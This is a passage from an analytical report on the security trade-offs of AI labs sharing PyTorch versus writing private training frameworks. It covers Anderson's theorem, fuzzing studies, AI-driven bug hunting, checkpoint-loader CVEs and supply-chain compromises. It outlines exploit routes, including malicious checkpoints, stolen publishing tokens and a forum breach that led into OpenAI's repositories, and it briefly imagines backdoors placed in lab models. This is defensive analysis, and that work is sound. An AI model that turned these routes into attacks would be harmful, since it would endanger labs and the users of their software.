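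A disagreement doesn't tell the lab which framework is at fault. In the model, exactly one of the two is wrong in 18 per cent of years, and each time the engineers have to stop and find the mistake. With a third framework they could go with the majority, which would be wrong in at most 2.8 per cent of years. But if all three had access to the weights, the risk of theft would be 27 per cent.

A lab can avoid most of this conflict by running the second framework only on separate machines, with a small test model whose weights are worthless to a thief. A flaw in that framework would then leave the risk of theft at 10 per cent, and the lab would keep much of the benefit of checking. But the comparison would miss mistakes that appear only at full scale, such as an error in how thousands of chips exchange gradients.

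### How the four harms grow

Weight theft comes closest to being a harm where the first breach causes most of the damage. If the labs' models are about equally capable, a thief with one model can do most of what a thief with all five could. A shared framework then looks better, because thieves get a model in about 10 years out of 100, compared with 41 with separate frameworks. Timing adds to this advantage because models go out of date quickly, so a thief gains more from stealing one every few years than from stealing five on the same day and then none for a decade.

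This changes if one lab is well ahead of the rest and only its weights matter. That lab runs one framework in either arrangement, so the chance of losing the important model is 10 per cent both ways. The companies' own losses also add up differently, because each has paid for its own training run and is harmed by a theft even if another company's weights were stolen first.

Lost working time grows roughly in proportion to the number of labs affected. At the earlier assumed cost of $4.8 million a day for an idle cluster of 100,000 chips, five clusters idle for a day each cost $24 million in total, whether they stop together or in different years. A lab that cares mainly about this harm should choose whichever framework breaks least often and is quickest to repair. Simultaneous failures would do more harm than separate ones if they also stopped labs from running their finished models, because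 customers can switch to a competitor when one lab's service is down but not when all five are.

Sabotage is different because an unaffected lab is useful to everyone else. If one lab's model contains a backdoor, its customers can switch to another company's model while engineers investigate, and researchers have clean models to compare it with. If the same malicious release has put a backdoor in all five labs' models, there may be no clean model of similar ability left. An attacker could also trigger all the backdoors at once. Governments and customers would then have to choose between doing without the models and using ones they knew were unsafe. It therefore seems a more reasonable guess that this harm grows with the square of the number of affected labs than in proportion to it, which makes the case for several frameworks stronger.

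The harm from wrong results that nobody notices probably grows in the same way, though each case does less damage. A lab whose models learn less than they should from a given amount of computing may suspect its software when a competitor does better, but if all the labs have the same error, the poor result looks normal. An outside evaluator who repeats a lab's safety test on the same framework could get the same wrong number and take it as confirmation.

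Honest mistakes involve no attacker, so separate frameworks gain nothing from attackers dividing their effort, and they bear the full effect of having fewer testers. If having fewer testers made such mistakes twice as likely in each separate framework, there would be twice as many on average. But with harm growing as the square, the average harm would still be lower for separate frameworks, at 1.8 against 2.5 for a shared one. It would remain lower until each separate framework was two and a half times as likely as the shared one to contain such a mistake.

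## How much scrutiny the shared code gets, and whom it helps

A lab that replaces PyTorch with private software loses PyTorch's outside testers, but it also stops showing its code to attackers. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* compares the two effects using a theorem he first proved in 2002. The theorem caused some concern at the time because people took it to mean that publishing source code makes no difference to security.

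### Anderson's theorem

The theorem starts with a program that contains many bugs, some of which cause failures often and others very rarely. Suppose bug i causes failures at an average rate of Eᵢ per hour of testing. The chance that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt), which falls quickly for a common bug and slowly for a rare one. The program's remaining failure rate is the sum, over all the bugs, of each bug's rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there:

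Σ Eᵢ·e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code, and a lower K is better. The approximation works when common and rare bugs are about equally numerous, so that a program has roughly as many bugs that appear once in 1,000 hours as once in 10,000. After 1,000 hours, testers have removed most of the first group but few of the second. To halve the failure rate, they have to double the total testing time. Engineers had already seen this slow improvement in the bug records of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

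An attacker looking for a way in does much the same work as a tester, so K/t also measures how quickly an attacker finds the next flaw. Now suppose the company that makes the program keeps its source code secret, and that this makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson quotes an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If nothing else changed, the attacker's rate would fall to K/(λt). But if the company's testers also have to work without the source, their t hours remove only as many bugs as t/λ hours would have removed with it. The attacker therefore faces a buggier program, and the two effects cancel:

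K / (λ · t/λ) = K/t

Anderson had commercial products such as Windows in mind. A few dozen employees test such a product with access to the source code, and then tens of thousands of outsiders test it without the source. The outsiders do so much more testing that they soon account for nearly all of the improvement.

### A private framework tested by its owners

An AI lab's in-house framework is different because everyone who tests it works at the lab and can read the source. Secrecy slows the attackers without slowing the testers. If the lab's framework has had t_p hours of effective testing and the shared one t_s, attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λt_p) in the first and K/t_s in the second. With code of equal initial quality, the private framework is harder to attack if

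t_p > t_s / λ

If λ is 3, the lab needs more than a third of the testing the shared framework gets, and if λ is 5, more than a fifth. These fractions double if the lab's code starts out twice as buggy.

The table shows how quickly attackers find flaws in the private framework compared with the shared one. A value below 1 means the private framework is safer.

| Private framework's testing, as a share of the shared one's | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | Attacker has stolen the source (λ = 1) |
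|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.67 | 0.4 | 2 |
| One third | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| One fifth | 1.67 | 1 | 5 |
| One twentieth | 6.7 | 4 | 20 |

Theft of the code removes the advantage of secrecy. If a lab does a quarter of the testing that PyTorch gets and relies on secrecy to make up the difference, a theft leaves its framework four times as easy to attack as PyTorch, and the lab may not know the code was stolen. The risk isn't remote, since the TanStack attackers got into some of OpenAI's internal repositories.

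Until the code is stolen, though, the estimate of 3 to 5 is probably too low, because it describes software that outsiders can buy and run. An attacker normally can't run a lab's private framework. But secrecy doesn't protect the lab from honest mistakes in its own code. The lab runs that code constantly and will encounter its bugs at a rate of K/t_p, whatever λ is. With a fifth of the shared framework's testing, it should expect five times as many crashes and wrong results. The theorem therefore gives a more favorable result for private software when the lab's main worry is theft than when it is silent numerical error.

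### Where the assumptions fail

Anderson's result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent of one another, that testers find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. PyTorch has enough bugs, but the other assumptions hold less well.

Bugs aren't independent, because programmers repeat their mistakes. Anderson's example is the specialised processors that banks use to protect cash-card PINs. For most of two decades, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A private framework could have the same history, and look sound for years because nobody hostile has examined it.

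People also don't search for bugs at random. Testers try whatever is easy to run on their own equipment. Experienced testers and attackers concentrate on recently added code, where most bugs are. Anyone can see which code is new in a public repository. Fixes also take time. According to one study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported them.

A very large number of rare bugs favours attackers even if all the assumptions hold. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker needs only one bug, and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 0.1 per cent.

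The number of users is also a poor measure of t. Around 2004, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux. If users were equivalent to testers and the code was equally good, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but people were reporting about 50 vulnerabilities a year in both. Anderson inferred that Linux had better code, more effective testers or both. So to compare PyTorch with private software, we need to know what people have actually tested.

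### What searches of PyTorch have found

Much of the direct evidence comes from fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program many generated inputs to provoke failures. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FUEL, a fuzzer built around two language models. One model writes a small PyTorch program and its input. FUEL runs the program both in eager mode and through PyTorch's compiler, and records a possible bug if the outputs differ by more than a small tolerance or if only one version crashes. The other model analyzes the outcome, including which lines of PyTorch the test reached, to guide the next test.

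FUEL's developers reported 98 bugs in PyTorch. The PyTorch team confirmed 87 and had fixed 53 by the time the paper was written. FUEL's developers also reported six bugs in TensorFlow, Google's older framework. The TensorFlow team confirmed all six but hadn't fixed any. Fourteen of the bugs across both frameworks received CVE numbers.

One of those bugs produced a wrong answer, a kind of fault that CVE lists usually omit. PyTorch's compiler had merged several operations and assumed that an index was always positive, though it could be zero. The compiled program returned about −2.36, while eager mode returned −1.78. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority and fixed it at once.

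These results partly support many-eyes security. A university group with four GPUs found dozens of real mistakes, and the maintainers fixed more than half of them. But the language models cost only about $41 for the whole evaluation, or 39 cents per bug. If bugs were that cheap to find, few people can have searched the code this way before.

Running more tests doesn't necessarily find more bugs. In a 24-hour comparison on PyTorch, an older fuzzer called NeuRI ran 632,310 tests and found two new bugs. TitanFuzz, which tests functions one at a time, ran 40,721 and found none. FUEL ran 3,587 and found eight, partly because it tested operations similar to those where it had already found bugs. For example, after finding a bug in the operation that shifts bits right, it tested the one that shifts them left and found a similar bug. An attacker can do the same, starting from any bug report that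 PyTorch's developers publish.

FUEL measured its coverage in lines of Python, so its figures reveal little about the kernels that do the arithmetic. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, tested those directly. They wrote down the rules that valid settings must obey for 13 kinds of operation. In a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, one such rule is

output size = (input size + 2 × padding − spacing × (grid size − 1) − 1) / step + 1

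A mathematical solver then generated unusual settings that still obeyed the rules, and an NVIDIA tool monitored each kernel's memory use. One test required PyTorch to produce an output more than 67 million columns wide.

Li and colleagues found 13 unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Seven were memory errors, in which a kernel read or wrote memory it shouldn't have. Five of those seven, all in PyTorch, produced no error message, so an ordinary user would not have noticed them. They tested a 2024 version of PyTorch. Later releases may have fewer of the PyTorch bugs, but a lab that pinned that version would still have all of them.

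Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, searched PyTorch for bugs without running it. Their tool, PHOENIX, gives a language model descriptions of typical bugs and has it trace how facts about an array, such as its shape and number format, pass from Python into C++ and GPU code. It looks for places where the lower layer relies on something the upper layer never checked. PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, 31 of them real bugs. Two conventional analysis tools raised 390 alarms between them and found one real bug. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs and accepted 20 patches from the researchers.

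One of those patches corrected a gradient calculation for three-dimensional data in a particular memory layout. PyTorch had left out the depth when working out where each sample's gradients began, so it could read gradients from the wrong part of the batch and return a wrong answer without crashing.

Two fuzzers that Yang and colleagues ran for comparison found 20 bugs, only one of which was among the 31 that PHOENIX found. The lists would have overlapped much more if either search had come close to finding every bug. Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second, and the same arithmetic here gives 31 × 20 / 1, or 620 bugs. That figure is far too uncertain to use as an estimate, because the tools look for different kinds of bug and so would rarely find the same ones anyway.

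PyTorch has also had some paid scrutiny. In January and February 2026, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch, which runs finished PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. They made 42 findings, eight of them high-severity (Woeste, *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!*), and worked with PyTorch's maintainers on fixes. The auditors concentrated on how ExecuTorch loads and checks model files, and thought the whole component needed a fuller review. Labs don't train large models with ExecuTorch, so the audit is better evidence of what paid experts can find in a few weeks than of how safe a training run is.

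### The code few outsiders can test

Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, blamed the serious open-source flaws of 2014, the year of Heartbleed, on a lack of scrutiny. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. With training frameworks, people who want to examine the code may also lack the equipment to do so.

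After 24 hours, FUEL had reached about 97,000 of PyTorch's 322,839 lines, or 30 per cent. It compared the outputs of small models and wasn't designed to test gradients, although its developers suggest this as an extension. A lab depends heavily on gradients, communication between thousands of chips and jobs that run for weeks. A test that finishes in seconds on one machine exercises little of this.

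Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, compared what researchers test with what developers worry about. They sorted 3,000 reports that the developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore treated as high priority into 21 types. Four testing methods that alter existing models and compare the results across frameworks had found only eight of these types. The methods did worst on performance problems during training, such as slow execution or a loss that behaves strangely. About 7 per cent of the reports described crashes after a model had run normally for a while, which a short test would probably miss.

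Framework developers had ignored most of the bugs that these methods reported, often because the altered models looked nothing like real ones. Mu and colleagues found 39 bugs of their own, of which developers confirmed 31 and fixed eight. The PHOENIX team got a much higher proportion of its bugs fixed by sending patches. For PyTorch, outside scrutiny seems to help most when the person who finds a bug also fixes it.

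PHOENIX did find one bug in the code for distributed training. Several GPUs shared a block of memory for signalling to one another, and PyTorch had to calculate how many channels fitted into it. The right answer is the size of the block divided by the product of 4 bytes and the number of GPUs. The code was missing a pair of brackets, so PyTorch divided by 4 and then multiplied by the number of GPUs. With eight GPUs and a block of 2,048 bytes, 64 channels fit, but PyTorch would have accepted 4,096. A GPU that used one of the extra channels could have read or written outside the block.

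PHOENIX found this bug by analyzing the code alone, whereas a fuzzer would have needed a particular arrangement of several GPUs to trigger it. Such static analysis therefore lets people without a cluster check some of the software that runs on one. It is less likely to find timing faults that arise when thousands of machines send messages in an unexpected order.

More people have worked on the danger of opening outside checkpoints, but they have covered it unevenly. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that many defences handle only one file format, often pickle. These defences also act only when the file loads, although an attacker can design a file to misuse the framework later, when the model runs. Their tool monitors the program's requests to the operating system during loading, training and use, and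 treats anything unexpected as suspicious.

Custom kernels probably get the least outside attention. If a lab keeps a kernel private, only its own staff can test it, even if the surrounding code is standard PyTorch. Two of the GPU-Fuzz researchers needed about a month to work out the rules for their 13 kinds of operation. A lab that writes hundreds of fused kernels would have to do similar work for each new design or find a way to automate it.

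The case for the shared framework is therefore weaker where the code is hardest to test. Suppose only five labs can test the code for very large clusters, and each does the same amount of testing. If all five report what they find to PyTorch, a lab that leaves to write its own version has a fifth as much testing behind it, and it breaks even against attackers only if λ is 5. If just two of the five report their findings, the departing lab has half as much testing as the shared code, which is enough even with λ at 3. Its version would still have twice as many honest mistakes as the shared code. For ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication, which millions of people run, a lab would find it much harder to reach even a fifth of the shared code's testing.

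### Whether more developers make code safer

Meneely and Williams (2009) found that in the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer developers. They compared the kernel's known vulnerabilities with its version-control logs, which record who changed each file and when. If Raymond was right that many eyes make bugs shallow, one might instead expect files that many developers have worked on to contain fewer flaws.

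Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* added the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark in 2011 and found the same pattern in both. Across the three projects, files with six or more developers were more likely to be vulnerable. Meneely contrasted Raymond's view with that of the software engineer Fred Brooks, who stressed the effort that coordination takes. Developers who don't know what the others are doing may make changes that are harmless separately and unsafe together.

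This is weaker evidence against Raymond than it looks. More people change files that are large, important or difficult, and such files would probably have more flaws anyway. Researchers also learn about a vulnerability only when somebody finds it, so a file many people examine can look worse than one nobody reads. And Raymond was mainly talking about people who test and debug code, while version-control logs record who changes it.

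In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing Raymond's claim by counting reviewers in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed security flaws. A few reviewers with that experience may therefore be more useful than many without it, which is encouraging for a lab that can afford to hire them.

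Ordinary users may also be better at finding ordinary bugs than security flaws. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) found that bugs and vulnerabilities in Chromium were quite different, and that a file's record of ordinary bugs was a poor guide to its vulnerabilities. Users who get a crash or a strange result will often report it, but few try to break into their own computers with a malformed checkpoint, so PyTorch's millions of users probably do more for its reliability than for its security.

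### AI searches of public and private code

The traditional case for shared code rests on the assumption that scrutiny comes from people and that a private project can't attract enough of them. AI tools make this less true. AISLE, a security company, used its AI system to search for flaws in OpenSSL, the encryption library that had contained Heartbleed. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the system found three of the four flaws that OpenSSL announced in September 2025, all 12 in January 2026 and five of the seven in April. AISLE explained in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) that people at the company chose the targets and supervised, while the system did the searching.

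Three of the January flaws dated from 1998 to 2000. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes with approval an AISLE account saying that they had survived two decades of audits and millions of processor-hours of fuzzing. OpenSSL rated one of the 12 as high severity and all five of the April flaws as low, so most were less serious than Heartbleed. AISLE sells its system and has a reason to advertise these results, but OpenSSL's own advisories record who found each flaw. If one of the most carefully examined libraries in the world still had bugs from the 1990s, PyTorch, which is much younger and changes much faster, probably still has many undiscovered bugs.

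Finding flaws faster also creates work for the people who fix them. Fort's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* acknowledges that some maintainers were worried when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, because they were already short of time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, cancelled their bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, after a flood of poor AI-written reports. AISLE reduced the work for OpenSSL's maintainers by supplying the fixes for 10 of its 20 flaws.

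Unfixed bugs are a particular problem for a public framework. FUEL's developers posted their bug reports on GitHub, where attackers could read reports of 34 confirmed PyTorch bugs that nobody had yet fixed. A lab that finds a bug in its private code can keep it secret until a fix is ready, but PyTorch can do this only for bugs that people report privately.

AI searches could help private software more than shared software. Suppose PyTorch has had 100 units of effective testing and a lab's own framework has had 10. With λ at 3, attackers find flaws in the lab's framework 100/(3 × 10), or 3.3, times as fast as in PyTorch. If AI searches add 200 units to each, the totals become 300 and 210, and the ratio falls to 300/(3 × 210), or 0.48. Theft of the source code would also matter less. It would make the lab's framework ten times as easy to attack as PyTorch before the AI searches, but only 1.4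 times as easy afterwards.

PyTorch might well get more AI testing than a private framework, because several companies and universities search it for bugs at no cost to the labs. A lab with its own framework would have to pay for the searches itself. At 39 cents per bug, the cost doesn't seem a serious obstacle, even if it rises steeply once the easy bugs are gone. An AI lab can also search with its own best models, sometimes before anyone outside has access to them. It is more likely to run short of engineers who can judge the reports and fix the code than of money for the searches.

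Attackers get similar tools, and Schneier expects both offence and defence to use them. In Anderson's terms, faster searching increases both the number of tests attackers run each year and the defenders' total, t. If attackers search ten times as fast and defenders have only tripled their total testing, attackers find flaws 3.3 times as often as before. The defenders' testing accumulates, however, because a fixed bug stays fixed in later versions. A framework may therefore be in most danger soon after a new tool appears, before its developers have used the tool thoroughly. Attackers have to steal a private framework's code before they can search it this way, so the new tools make that code more valuable to a thief.

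Searching for flaws first helps defenders only if attackers would have found the same ones. Anderson describes security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that they mostly wouldn't have. If software has many unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes it more secure, but announcing that flaw makes every unpatched copy easy to attack, so disclosure could do more harm than good.

The OpenSSL results suggest that independent searches often find the same flaws. AISLE reported one of the April flaws on 6 January 2026, and an Anthropic researcher independently reported it 63 days later. Other teams, including one from the Chinese company Tencent, also found two more of AISLE's five, so at least three of the five had more than one discoverer. Five flaws are a tiny sample, but a defender who searches OpenSSL with good AI tools probably removes some flaws that attackers would have used.

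But PHOENIX and the fuzzers had only one bug in common. The OpenSSL teams may have overlapped more because they used similar methods, or because OpenSSL has fewer bugs left to find. Either way, a lab that wants to find bugs before attackers do should search its code in several different ways before spending more on the method it already uses.

A mathematical proof offers a way out of this race, because it can rule out a whole class of flaws. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but nobody has to read them, because a computer checks every step.

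EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 of the small programs that fuzzers use to feed data to the libraries. Each proof shows that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzzer tries only a sample of inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A better search tool doesn't help an attacker against the code that a proof covers, as long as the real machine behaves like the simplified one in the proof.

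These proofs are still a long way from covering a training framework. They concern programs that run one operation at a time on a model of a RISC-V processor, while a training job runs many thousands of operations at once on GPUs or TPUs. A program can also be free of memory errors and still compute the wrong result. A proof of this kind might not have caught the gradient bug that PHOENIX found, since reading the wrong sample's gradients needn't cause a crash. Ruling it out would require stating exactly what the right gradient is and proving that the kernel computes it. That would be easier for a lab with a few dozen kernels of its own than for PyTorch, which has to support thousands of operations on many kinds of chip.

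## How quickly labs should install new versions

A fix for a flaw in PyTorch protects a lab only once the lab installs it, which is a reason to install every release as soon as it comes out. But attackers sometimes publish a malicious release, and labs that install new versions immediately are the most likely to get it before anybody notices. The right delay depends on how fast attackers exploit known flaws and how fast somebody spots a malicious release.

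### PyTorch's restricted checkpoint loader

A pickle checkpoint can run code when somebody opens it, so in 2022 PyTorch's developers added a restricted way of loading checkpoints, which users turned on with the setting weights_only=True. It was supposed to accept only simple kinds of data, such as arrays, lists and dictionaries, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*. The developers made it the default in version 2.6.0, released at the end of January 2025.

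The new default stopped some old checkpoints from loading. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki wrote that files containing only plain arrays would still load, but loading a whole saved model object would fail unless users set `weights_only=False`. A team with many old files therefore had a reason to delay the update, or to install it and turn the protection off.

Ji'an Zhou, a security researcher at Alibaba Cloud, found two ways to defeat the restricted loader. The first, CVE-2025-32434, became public on 18 April 2025. In the advisory published by OSV (2025), Zhou pointed out that people who knew the unrestricted loader was unsafe were relying on the restricted one for protection. The flaw affected PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. A contributor to Hanwate's (2025) bug report for the Linux distribution Fedora traced the flaw to an old file format, which PyTorch loaded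 without applying the restriction, so this report calls it the format flaw.

Zhou also discovered CVE-2026-24747, a flaw in the restricted loader itself. The loader didn't properly check some of the instructions and size information in a file, so a malformed checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps let an attacker run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

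| | Format flaw (CVE-2025-32434) | Memory flaw (CVE-2026-24747) |
|---|---|---|
| First public report | 18 April 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| PyTorch release with the fix | 2.6.0, end of January 2025 | 2.10.0, January 2026 |
| Security advisory | 18 April 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Debian 11 | Fixed on 1 December 2025 | Fix postponed |
| Debian 12 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Debian 13 | Fixed | Vulnerable |
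| Debian's testing version | Fixed | Fixed |

One of the two flaws became public at the start of the repair process and the other at the end. PyTorch released version 2.6.0, which fixed the format flaw, about 11 weeks before the advisory, so a lab that updated during those weeks was protected before most attackers could have heard of the flaw. Waiting a week to install the new version would have made no difference.

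Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5024 · Facebook · Pytorch* (2025) dates the first publication of the memory flaw to 17 September 2025, about four months before the fixed release. The vulnerability record from CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, links to a discussion on PyTorch's public issue tracker and labels it as containing an exploit. A lab that installed every stable release on the day it came out would still have been exposed for those four months, because no release contained the fix. According to the CIRCL record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks that used the flaw by 30 January 2026.

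Linux distributions, which repackage other projects' software for their own users, took longer. Debian 11 received its fix for the format flaw on 1 December 2025, more than seven months after disclosure (Leidert, 2025, *Debian LTS Advisory DLA-4389-1*). Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, dates a public demonstration of the exploit to a week earlier (*PyTorch*, 2025). Debian's maintainers classed the memory flaw as a "minor issue" (Debian, *CVE-2026-24747*) and left it in two releases.

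Labs probably don't get PyTorch from Debian, so these dates are only indirect evidence about labs. But pinning, or depending on one fixed version, can cause the same delay. At the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Zhou and a colleague described related weaknesses in how PyTorch opens another kind of saved model. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* reports that projects that pinned PyTorch had left their users exposed long after the fixes.

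Debian lists at least three more such flaws from 2026 in PyTorch's code for loading saved data, none of them fixed in any Debian version. A lab that keeps its checkpoints in a format that holds only numbers has much less need to install each fix quickly.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Delays like the memory flaw's four months without a fixed release may become more typical as AI tools find flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them. The best figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to search widely used software for flaws. By 22 May 2026 they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that verification, disclosure and patching now limit progress.

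By that day, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, according to its public dashboard (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Maintainers had fixed 97 of them, or 6 per cent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in early June.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or 12 per cent. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes. Garrity used the project's public ledger, where Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September but marked 15 more flaws as fixed. The ledger may lag behind the real repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September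 that Anthropic had just updated it for the first time since May. On either count, maintainers haven't yet fixed the great majority of the flaws.

Some of the reports may not deserve a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 from Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. But the outside firms Anthropic pays to check its findings judged 94 per cent of the 6,376 they reviewed to be real, though Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without that check.

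These numbers cover open-source software in general, and training frameworks might do better or worse. They still matter for timing, because when a flaw has gone unfixed for six months, a lab that takes another week to install the fix adds little to the danger.

The danger from a flaw can rise sharply once a fix is released, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Attackers were trying to exploit Heartbleed within a day of its announcement. Anthropic notes that some maintainers have shipped fixes without publishing an advisory, so a lab that hurries only when there is an advisory will treat those releases as routine.

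### A fix that didn't reach OpenAI's forum

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron gained access to OpenAI's internal code repositories. On 23 July 2026, they started examining how OpenAI's public help forum handles uploaded images. Two days later they had access to the repositories. They proposed one harmless change in the main repository as proof, then stopped.

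The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used discussion program, which passed certain uploaded images to a library called libheif. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 inspect the installed copy of libheif, which came from Debian, and Claude found that it lacked some security fixes. The library's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier but hadn't described the change as a security fix, and Debian's copy never received it.

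The researchers used that flaw to take control of the forum. A separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them into employees' ChatGPT accounts, some of which were connected to the company's code. OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the first report, and Discourse had a fix ready within two days. The missing fix was only part of the cause, since any other way into the forum would have led to the same sign-in mistake.

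The delay happened two suppliers away from OpenAI, in a package that Discourse used and Debian maintained, and nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI chose to delay an update. Even an administrator who updated Discourse promptly might have kept the old library, because updating from the program's web page didn't necessarily replace the system image underneath. A lab can have the same problem if it installs the newest PyTorch on a system image it built a year ago.

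### How long malicious releases last

The best-documented case close to PyTorch itself happened in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package called torchtriton that the project kept on its own index. Somebody registered the same name on PyPI, and pip, the standard installer, gave PyPI precedence. As a result, Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip from 25 to 30 December got that person's package instead of the project's.

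When a program imported the package, it uploaded details of the machine, the user's login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, after about five days (PyTorch, 2022). Stable releases weren't affected. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data.

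On 30 April 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles the routine parts of a training program. Its main package gets about 311,000 downloads a day, according to Snyk. Version 2.6.3 came out 13 minutes after 2.6.2, and a user might have taken it for a quick fix. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* explains that 2.6.3 contained the same malware, with small changes that made it harder to detect. Both versions stole cloud and GitHub credentials as soon as a program imported them.

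Neither compromised version had a matching release on GitHub, so Costa concludes in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that the attackers bypassed the project's normal build process. The maintainers were still investigating the cause on 12 May, according to their advisory in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026). Researchers reportedly noticed the malware after 18 minutes, and PyPI quarantined it after 42. Costa says only "within hours".

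LiteLLM had malicious releases twice in 2026. In March, attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its packages. According to Akamai, they had used a stolen token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub tool. This exposed LiteLLM's publishing token, which the attackers used on 24 March to publish two malicious versions on PyPI.

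PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. LiteLLM said the packages were live for about 40 minutes. Another analysis, quoted by Willison (2026), counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over its longer period. PyPI's times are probably the most reliable because it runs the index and carried out the quarantine. The malware was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro reports that a mistake in the code made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Better-written malware might have lasted longer.

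The October attack started with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff quickly noticed the error and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used it to steal GitHub credentials, including those of two engineers. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, and any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's credentials to start the release and the other's to approve it.

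A release schedule designed to get fixes to users faster also made it easier to send them malware. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the package reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23.

| Malicious release | How attackers published it | Time to first warning | Time to quarantine |
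|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Registered PyTorch's package name on PyPI | About 5 days | No exact figure |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Bypassed the normal build process | 18 minutes (reported) | 42 minutes (reported) |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Token exposed through Trivy | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key, then stolen GitHub credentials | 27 min | 1 h 44 min |

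### Waiting zero, one or seven days

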